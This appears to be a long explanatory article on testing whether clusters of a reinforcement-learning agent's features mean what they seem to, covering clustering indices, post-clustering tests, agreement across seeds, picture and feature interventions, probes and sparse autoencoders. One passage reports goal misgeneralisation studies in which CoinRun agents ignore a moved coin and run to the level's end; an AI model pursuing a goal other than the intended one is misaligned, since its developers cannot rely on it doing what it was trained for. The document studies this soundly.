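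A cluster can pass this test and still be hard to interpret. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) examined whether codes capture semantic information in agents that learn a model of their environment, and found that the codes have limited interpretability. It also points out that van den Oord and colleagues never claimed that vector quantisation makes networks easier to interpret, although several later papers did. Researchers may expect each code to have a meaning because a short list of codes looks like a vocabulary.

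### Scores from the space that made the labels

Clustering indices, such as the silhouette score, condense the quality of a grouping into one number. Another, the Calinski-Harabasz index, divides the variance between k groups by the variance within them:

CH = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

B is the sum, over all states, of the squared distance from the state's group average to the overall average. W is the sum of squared distances from the states to their group averages, and n is the number of states. The Davies-Bouldin index pairs each group with the neighbour it overlaps most and divides the two groups' combined spread by the distance between their centres. Lower values are better.

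None of these indices can distinguish real groups from a continuous cloud of points that has been split into parts. For example, if 1,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 are split at 0.5, the average silhouette score is 0.63, the Calinski-Harabasz index is about 3,000, and the Davies-Bouldin index is 0.5, even though the data has no gap. Someone who saw only these numbers could easily conclude that the data contains two groups.

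Zhang and colleagues applied the silhouette score and related indices, and the results favoured the FDR space. But the module assigns its labels in that space, giving each point the number of its nearest centre. The labels therefore produce compact regions there almost by construction, and they can only lose compactness in another space.

A simple case shows how large this advantage is. If each of the 1,000 points has a second coordinate, also spread evenly between 0 and 1 but unrelated to the first, labels made by splitting the first coordinate have a silhouette score of 0.63 on that coordinate and about 0 on the second. Labels made by splitting the second coordinate reverse these scores. The coordinate used to make the labels scores higher in both cases, even though the two coordinates are equally good.

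A fairer comparison of two spaces uses labels that come from neither, such as whether the agent jumps within the next ten steps. Scoring two clusterings in the original features removes the advantage of a map that makes clusters look better separated than they are. This is not enough for a jointly trained agent, because the losses may have rearranged its features, so the plain PPO agent's features are a better reference.

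The score also needs a null value, which is the score expected from data without clusters. One can generate artificial features from a single normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, cluster them the same way, and compute their score. If the real features score 0.31 and 100 artificial sets score between 0.28 and 0.32, the score is no evidence of separate groups. Real features from the Procgen encoder are never negative and may often be exactly zero, so a single normal distribution is only a rough substitute. A second null case is worth adding, with more realistic features such as those from an untrained network.

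The artificial table can also test the map. Training a new FDR network and codebook on it shows what map the method produces when there are no clusters to find. If that map has eight neat islands, the islands on the agent's map lose most of their value as evidence. The network is tiny and no game has to run, so this should take far less time than training an agent.

### Testing differences after clustering

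Once the states have labels, a researcher might run a t-test on each feature to see which ones differ between two clusters. The t statistic is the difference between the two clusters' averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and absolute values above about 2 usually count as significant.

Clustering breaks this test. Draw 1,000 numbers from one normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and put the negative numbers in one group and the positive ones in the other. The group averages are about −0.8 and 0.8, and the standard deviation within each group is about 0.6. The t statistic is then

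t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 42

The corresponding p-value is practically zero, although all the numbers came from the same distribution. An ordinary t-test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the numbers. Here the groups were chosen using the numbers, so the group averages had to differ.

Testing on new data does not solve the problem by itself. A researcher might find the boundary using 500 numbers, label another 500 by which side they fall on, and test only those. The t statistic would still be about 30, because each new number's value still determines its group. The same thing happens when a researcher fits a codebook to one set of Ninja episodes and tests for feature differences in another.

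Selective inference corrects the calculation by including only datasets that the algorithm would have divided into the same groups. The test then measures how often the group averages in those datasets would differ as much as the observed ones do. In the example, splitting any sample from a single normal distribution at zero gives averages about 1.6 apart, so the observed difference is unremarkable. Statisticians have developed such tests for k-means and hierarchical clustering, but the tests rely on assumptions about the distribution of the data.

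Another solution, data thinning, splits every number into two independent parts. Suppose each number x has normal noise with a known standard deviation of 1. The researcher draws a random number z from the same noise distribution and computes x + z and x − z. The noise in the two results is independent, so the researcher can form the groups using x + z and then test whether they differ in x − z.

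For the 1,000 numbers from one distribution, this t statistic is usually between −2 and 2, as it should be when there are no real groups. If half the numbers instead come from a group centred at −2 and half from a group centred at 2, the statistic is about 30. The test therefore avoids the false positive and still detects a real difference of this size.

Agents' features violate the assumptions of both methods, since nobody knows their noise distribution and many of their values may be zero. It is usually more practical to test a variable that wasn't used to assign the cluster labels, such as the number of steps until the level ends. The agent's current action probabilities are a poor choice because the policy head calculates them from the same features that determined the cluster.

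The test also has to account for the similarity between states from the same episode. Suppose a sample has 80 states from each of 320 episodes, and any two states from the same episode have a correlation of 0.5 in the quantity of interest. An average over all 25,600 states is then about as precise as an average over 25,600/(1 + 79 × 0.5), or 632, independent states. Treating all the states as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 6.4. Resampling whole episodes instead of single states avoids this error and doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

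### Agreement between retrained agents

An agent trained from a different random seed starts with different weights and has different experiences. If the same grouping appears in both agents, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. The training commands that Zhang and colleagues released accept any seed.

Both agents have to be compared on the same states. The researcher records both agents in the same levels, combines equal numbers of states from each, and runs both networks on the whole collection. Each state then has two cluster numbers, one from each network. The numbering is arbitrary, so the researcher compares only which states are grouped together.

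The Rand index is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both states in one cluster or by separating them. With many clusters this is misleadingly high. Two random assignments to eight equal clusters agree on 78% of pairs, mostly because both separate nearly everything. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, corrects for chance:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E), where E = A × B / N and M = (A + B) / 2

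T is the number of pairs that both clusterings put in the same cluster, A and B are the numbers of pairs that each clustering puts in the same cluster, and N is the total number of pairs. An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and random groupings with the same cluster sizes average 0.

Suppose two agents label eight Ninja states as follows:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
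| First agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

They disagree only about state 4. The first agent puts 6 + 6 = 12 pairs together and the second puts 3 + 10 = 13 together. Both agents put 3 + 6 = 9 of these pairs together, and there are 28 pairs in all. Chance would give 12 × 13 / 28 = 5.57 shared pairs, and M is 12.5, so

ARI = (9 − 5.57) / (12.5 − 5.57) ≈ 0.49

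The plain Rand index is 0.75. The ARI drops quickly here because moving a single state affects seven of the 28 pairs. In a recording of 25,000 states, moving one state would barely change it.

The ARI between two agents' clusters should be compared with two other values. The first is the ARI between two fits of the FDR network and codebook to one agent's fixed features. If this is 0.7, it would be unreasonable to expect more from two different agents. The second, which is just as important, is the ARI between each agent's clusters and the pixel clusters. If two agents agree at 0.6 only because both follow the layout of the screen, their agreement with the pixel clusters will be about as high.

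Repeated runs can also agree closely when the data has no gaps. If points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two centres will split them near the middle every time, so the runs agree almost perfectly on a boundary even though no gap separates the two halves. Agreement is necessary, but it shows only that a grouping is repeatable and leaves open whether the groups are separate.

Agreement may be low simply because the agents play differently. The researcher can check this by recomputing the ARI on only the states where the two agents have similar action probabilities. If the ARI rises sharply, much of the disagreement comes from differences in policy. Reporting the ARI separately for each agent's own recording also helps, since a network may group unfamiliar states erratically.

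Rare clusters have almost no effect on the ARI. Fifty accidents in a collection of 25,600 states form 1,225 of about 328 million pairs, so two agents' clusterings could differ completely on accidents and still have a high ARI. For each cluster, the researcher should therefore find the best match in the other agent and calculate the overlap, which is the number of states the two clusters share divided by the number in at least one of them. If one agent's accident cluster has 50 states, the other's has 60, and they share 40, the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57.

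Five agents in one game would take about 30 hours on hardware like that of Zhang and colleagues and give ten pairs to compare. Each agent appears in four pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researcher should therefore report the range of results across the pairs and not treat them as ten separate experiments.

### A checklist

The first five checks need only an existing agent and its recording, so it makes sense to do them before starting new training runs.

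1. Write down the settings that the training script actually passes, including the form of the FDR loss, the degrees of freedom of both curves, β and every stop-gradient.
2. Run the whole clustering procedure on artificial features without groups, and keep the resulting map next to the real one.
3. Cluster the raw pixels and the features of 20 untrained networks using the agent's own recording.
4. Compute every index in the original features and report its null value beside it.
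5. Test differences between clusters only on quantities that did not help to assign the labels, and resample whole episodes.
6. Train a plain PPO agent in the same game and cluster its features afterwards.
7. Train at least five agents from different seeds, and report both the ARI and the best overlap for each cluster.

If the clusters do no better than pixels at step 3, the remaining steps are probably not worth the computing time. If they fail only at step 6, the researcher can still use them to study agents that contain the module, but should not describe them as something PPO learns by itself.

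## Testing whether the agent uses what a cluster seems to represent

A cluster can pass all of these checks and still have the wrong label, because its pictures usually have several things in common and a person has to pick one of them. Even an accurate label may describe something that has no effect on what the agent does. To find out whether it has an effect, a researcher has to change the picture, the features or the code and measure how the agent responds.

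### A missing carrot and a missing mushroom

Zhang and colleagues noticed that some Jumper states in clusters 1 and 4 show no carrot, although both clusters' labels mention touching one. They suspected that the radar and its distance bar determine the cluster. To test this, they erased the carrot from one picture in cluster 4 and ran the edited picture through the network. The code was still 4, which they took as confirmation.

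The evidence is one edited picture and two unedited ones. If erasing the carrot changed the code in half of all such states, a single test would still show no change half the time. It would take about 30 unchanged results from randomly chosen episodes to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the code stays the same in at least 90% of states. This state stayed in cluster 4 without a visible carrot, but because nobody edited the radar, the test doesn't show whether the radar or the surrounding cave walls kept it there. Turning the radar's pointer while leaving the carrot in place would test the radar's effect directly.

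The evidence in the Ninja case is three unedited pictures. Two show consecutive states, the first in cluster 5 and the second in cluster 7, the "touches the mushroom" cluster. The third is also from cluster 7 but contains no mushroom, and the agent keeps moving back and forth along the ledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent decides to approach the mushroom when it detects a wall on the right, whether or not a mushroom is there.

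That may be true, but nobody removed the wall, and the end of a level has other recognisable features, such as its last platform. The pacing also doesn't quite fit this explanation, since the agent doesn't normally pace in cluster 7. If it paced because the mushroom was missing, its actions do depend on the mushroom, but the code doesn't reflect this.

### Same code, different action

Zhang and colleagues do not report what the Jumper agent did after they erased the carrot, and we can't determine it from the code. Erasing the carrot could change many features without moving the state's point on the map across a cluster border. The head receives all the features, so the action probabilities could still change a lot.

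*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found a similar mismatch between an agent's behaviour and its saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. In the Atari game Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse, usually because it died early, but the highlighting hardly changed.

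In Breakout, saliency maps highlight the tunnel in the bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel ended up, so the agent may have learned something about a particular place on the screen. The tunnel clusters that Zahavy and colleagues found in 2016 contained tunnels on the left, so their agent may also have learned something about that location.

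Tests like these are rare. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations, which identify how the input would have to differ for the agent to act differently, are still under-represented in the field.

### Moving the coin

Experiments with CoinRun show that a plausible label can be badly wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but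 pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

In ordinary levels, the cluster labels "reaching the coin", "reaching the wall" and "running right near the end of the level" would all have fitted this agent.

Langosco and colleagues then distinguished between these two alternatives. They compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The agent had apparently learned a policy of moving right, but value estimates that were higher at the wall.

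In the usual Procgen agent, the policy and the value estimate use the same features. A cluster at the end of the level can therefore mean one thing for the agent's actions and another for its value estimate, so the researcher has to specify which output a label explains.

Two later papers reproduced the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained in the default setting typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When the coin appeared at different places in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels had helped a great deal.

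Any experiment with a moved object needs a baseline agent for comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Editing the picture

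Before making edits, the researcher should write down what they expect the agent to do if the label is right. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which concept matters, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour results. For Ninja's cluster 7, the claim might be that the agent has learned to detect the right-hand wall and so walks to it even if the mushroom is somewhere else. The researcher could show this claim to be wrong by moving the mushroom.

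The edit should change one thing and leave a picture that the game could have produced. A grey patch over the carrot might disrupt the network simply because its training images contained no such patches. Moving the bunny to another part of the cave produces a normal picture but also changes the walls around it. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention because it alters more than intended. They recommend changing the state inside the game and having the game draw the new picture. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin.

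Some combinations, such as a radar that points away from the carrot, may be impossible in the game, so the researcher has to create them by editing the pixels. A control edit of the same size, in a part of the background that shouldn't matter, shows how much the network reacts just because pixels were changed.

For each state, the researcher records the code, the action probabilities and the return. Editing a single frame rarely affects the return, so the program should edit every frame the agent receives until the episode ends, without changing the game itself.

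In an example with invented numbers, a researcher takes 200 Jumper states, each from a different episode, in which the carrot is on the right and the code is 6. The radar points right.

| What the agent sees | States still in cluster 6 | Average probability of moving right | Episodes in which it reaches the carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 100% | 0.80 | 95% |
| Patch of background erased | 99% | 0.79 | 95% |
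| Carrot erased | 96% | 0.45 | 70% |
| Radar turned to the left | 20% | 0.60 | 60% |
| Carrot erased and radar turned | 15% | 0.20 | 25% |

If these results were real, Zhang and colleagues would be right that the radar largely determines the cluster. But the agent would not be relying only on the radar, because erasing the carrot lowers the average probability of moving right by 0.35. The 4% of states that left the cluster can't explain this drop. Even if their probability fell from 0.80 to zero, the average would fall by only 0.03. Most of the change in behaviour therefore happened in states that stayed in the cluster.

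### Replacing the features with a cluster average

Another intervention tests how much of the agent's decision the cluster label captures. At every step, the program finds the state's cluster and replaces the state's features with the cluster's average features, which the head then uses to choose an action. The researcher has to compute this average from the original features of the cluster's recorded states, because the codebook centre has only two coordinates and can't replace them. If the agent plays as well as before, the label contains nearly everything the policy needs.

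The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original action probabilities and the new ones measures the change in policy. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of two kinds of state, and the agent jumps with a probability of 0.95 in one kind and 0.05 in the other. With a linear head, replacing each state's features with the cluster average gives a jump probability of 0.5, which is wrong for every state, and the divergence is about 0.5 nats. The average jump probability across the cluster is unchanged, but the cluster label doesn't distinguish the states where the agent usually jumps from those where it rarely does.

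With eight clusters, the agent has only eight possible sets of action probabilities for the whole game, so its score will probably fall. The size of the drop is more informative when compared with the same test on clusters of raw pixels, or on 64 clusters instead of eight. In the invented example, suppose the Jumper agent normally scores 8.5. It scores 4.0 using the averages of eight clusters of its own features, 3.8 using eight pixel clusters, and 7.5 using 64 clusters of its own features. Even if people found the agent's eight clusters easy to understand, those clusters would then be hardly more useful to the policy than the pixel clusters.

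The test should include unfamiliar levels. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on small transformers, the kind of network used in language models. The models learned to match opening and closing brackets in nested sequences. They simplified the internal vectors that determine which earlier bracket a model attends to, either by replacing each vector with its nearest k-means centre or by projecting it onto a few dimensions.

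On familiar bracket patterns, models simplified to four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the originals. On new patterns, the original models still got nearly everything right, but the simplified ones often made different predictions. The simplified vectors apparently kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost the finer detail needed for unfamiliar patterns. A different simplification, which made the model attend to only one bracket, erred in the opposite direction by doing slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

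The gap between familiar and new data also appeared in models trained on Java code and tested on other languages, though not on more deeply nested Java. These models were not reinforcement learning agents, so the size of the effect in Procgen is unknown. But an agent whose features have been replaced by cluster averages could easily match the original in ordinary CoinRun levels and behave differently once the coin moves.

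A researcher can also edit the features in a chosen direction. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent trained on Procgen's Maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations within a layer) that seemed to track the cheese, and edited them to send the mouse elsewhere. They measured success by the probability of the path to the chosen square, averaged over all squares. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The comparison with moving the cheese is worth copying, because a successful edit shows that a feature matters but not how much of the behaviour it explains.

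### Changing the code alone

In Zhang and colleagues' module, the head receives the code as well as the features, so a researcher can keep the features fixed and change only the code. With a linear head, the researcher can calculate the effect without running the game, because it depends only on the sum of each action's weights. The released program divides the code by eight. If the weights for jumping add up to 1.2 and those for walking to 0.4, changing the code from 3 to 5 raises the score of jumping relative to walking by 2/8 × 0.8 = 0.2 in every state, which multiplies the odds of jumping rather than walking by 1.22.

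Changing the code shows how strongly it influences the agent, but little about what the cluster means. Changing a Ninja state's code from 3 to 5 only adds a constant to the head's inputs, with no information that the next ledge is lower. An agent that ignores the code may still respond to the ledges that put the state in its cluster.

An edit to the picture can change both the features and the code. To separate their effects, the researcher can run the agent on the edited picture twice, once with the new code and once with the old code.

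In their stop-gradient experiment, Zhang and colleagues also removed the code from the head's input, which in effect left ordinary PPO with a map attached. This agent scored about the same. An agent can evidently learn these games without receiving the code, but one trained with the code might still depend on it.

### Why an important feature may not form a cluster

Interventions can also reveal features that are missing from the clusters. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a 1, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for new lists.

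But the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers plotted the first two principal components, they saw two clear clusters, defined entirely by the easy answer. Someone looking at the plot could reasonably have concluded that the network computed nothing else.

For example, suppose one feature is 3 or −3 depending on the easy answer, and another is 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 0.25, so the easy answer accounts for 97% of the total, and k-means with two centres will split the data by it. But if the head weights the second feature six times as heavily as the first, both answers influence the output equally.

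Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both features affected the output. Shifting the activations along the direction for one answer reversed that answer without changing the other, unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a much smaller shift than reversing the easy one.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned both. The same may be true of accidents and other rare events in a game. But the direction of the bias isn't always predictable. In a test with pictures of coloured objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, represented shape most strongly. The usual Procgen encoder has such connections, so one can't assume that its clusters reflect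 whatever was easiest to learn.

A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), argues that analysing representations is still useful because the prominent features influence behaviour. Less prominent features are harder to find, since a researcher may need to know what to look for. In FruitBot, for instance, no cluster label mentions fruit. A researcher could test whether the agent responds to fruit by erasing a piece from the picture and recording how the action probabilities change.

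### Probes: asking about chosen properties

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A probe needs examples labelled with a property the researcher has already thought of, whereas a clustering algorithm finds groups without labels.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) used probes to test whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent was a three-layer recurrent network whose activations form a grid matching the 8-by-8 board. For each square, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box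 off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right or never.

The probes predicted these future events far better than probes that received only the board, so they were not just working out the answers themselves. When the agent had to wait five steps before acting, the predictions improved during the wait, which suggests that the agent was refining its plan.

To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for a chosen answer to the activations at particular squares. They designed levels with a short and a long solution and tried to make the agent take the long one, which it normally avoids. The table compares the success rates with those for random vectors of similar size, over 200 levels of each type.

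| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a readable cluster. It is also far more detailed, with two answers for each of 64 squares, or 128 at every step. A single label from 0 to 7 could not describe even one box's route. But the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, which is why a steering experiment needs them as a comparison.

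Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a similar Sokoban agent's plans without probes. Of the 96 channels in its hidden state, 59 represented future movements. Erasing the stored values of these channels at each step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Part of this difference comes from erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%. An automatic labelling method supported the findings in four other trained networks.

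They also compared two ways of changing the agent's next action. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and editing along a probe's direction in 20.7%. For the boxes, the two methods worked in 86.3% and 82.5% of cases. A probe can therefore find information in a network without finding the best way to change how the network uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders: several properties at once

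A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), this can help because a policy represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. Each direction in the dictionary is meant to correspond to just one quantity.

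Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent puts circles, stars, squares and triangles into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. A hidden rule, one of two possible rules, assigns each shape to a bucket, and the agent has to work out which rule applies. It usually tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move.

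In one episode, the agent tried to put a triangle into bucket 2, and the dictionary directions for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were both active. The game rejected the move. At the next step, the agent put a triangle into bucket 3, and the directions for "triangle" and "bucket 3" were active. The active directions showed that the shape had stayed the same and the bucket had changed. With one label per state, the two steps would just fall into different clusters. Covering every combination of four shapes and four buckets takes 16 clusters but only eight dictionary entries. For ten yes-or-no properties, it takes 1,024 clusters but only ten entries.

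The directions matched human concepts imperfectly. Tan and colleagues selected directions for which the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the direction was active. Together, the selected directions detected 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and all of those involving a given bucket. But when any of the selected directions for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each direction adds its own false alarms.

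Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's action scores, so we should expect some directions to match actions. They did not test whether changing a direction would change the agent's moves.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) describes a policy autoencoder with 192 directions, eight of them active at a time, and tests combinations of directions for steering. The paper warns that a useful intervention does not prove that any single direction represents one meaningful concept. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a language model and found that for 70.7% of the features they could interpret reliably, what activated the feature did not match its effect on the output. Similarly, a cluster's pictures could all show a wall while its effect on the policy is to make the agent run right.

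*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions. It scores features against events extracted from the robots' behaviour without using the autoencoder, which avoids some of the circularity. It also advises against assuming that the features will separate cleanly.

### Why clustering is still a good first step

The sparse autoencoder in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), another study of robot policies, has 2,048 features and keeps up to 64 of them for each state. A person can watch clips from eight clusters in an afternoon, but would need much longer to examine all those features and their combinations. Clustering also gives each state a single label, which is more convenient for cutting episodes into clips, counting how often a situation occurs or finding agents that are stuck.

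Clustering is particularly useful when researchers don't know which features to look for, because they can train a probe for "wall on the right" only after thinking of the wall. In Ninja, the states without a mushroom stood out because they were in a cluster whose other pictures showed one. The sensible next step would be to collect every state without a mushroom from cluster 7, train probes for "wall on the right" and "mushroom visible", and build levels in which the wall and the mushroom are in different places.
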